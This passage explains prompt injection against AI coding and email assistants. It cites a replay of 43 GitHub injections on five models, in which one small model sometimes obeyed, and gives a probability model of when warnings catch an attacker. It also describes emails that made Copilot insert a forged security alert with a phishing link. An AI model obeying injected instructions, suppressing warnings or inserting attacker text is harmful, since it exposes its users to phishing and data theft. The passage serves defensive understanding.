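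A model can also resist an attack without giving a useful warning. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real injections from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on five models with simulated tools. Four of the models never carried out an injected instruction, while the fifth, a small and fast one, obeyed in about one case in five. Some answers pointed out the injection, but Claude Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of the 43 raw runs and Claude Opus in 22. Dana could tell from an empty summary that something had gone wrong, but not which message was responsible.

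Warnings about failed attempts are most useful against a stranger who keeps trying. Suppose that each hostile email has a chance *w* of causing a warning and a chance *q* of fooling the assistant without one, and that the attempts are independent. If the stranger continues until one of these happens, the chance that the warning comes first is

P(warning first) = *w* / (*w* + *q*)

With invented values of *w* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, this is 98%. Dana could then delete the message and alert her employer before an attempt succeeded. She would get no such warning from a stranger who perfects an email on a private copy of the assistant and sends it once, because she would not see the earlier failures. That email may also have a much higher *q*.

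A warning from the model cannot be the only safeguard, because the attack targets that same model. If the model treats the stranger's instruction as legitimate, it has no reason to report it, and the instruction may also tell it not to. An attacker can also forge a warning. Permiso did this with emails that made Copilot add a false security alert containing a phishing link to its summary. Software should therefore show real warnings outside the summary, next to the receipts, where no email can add text or links.
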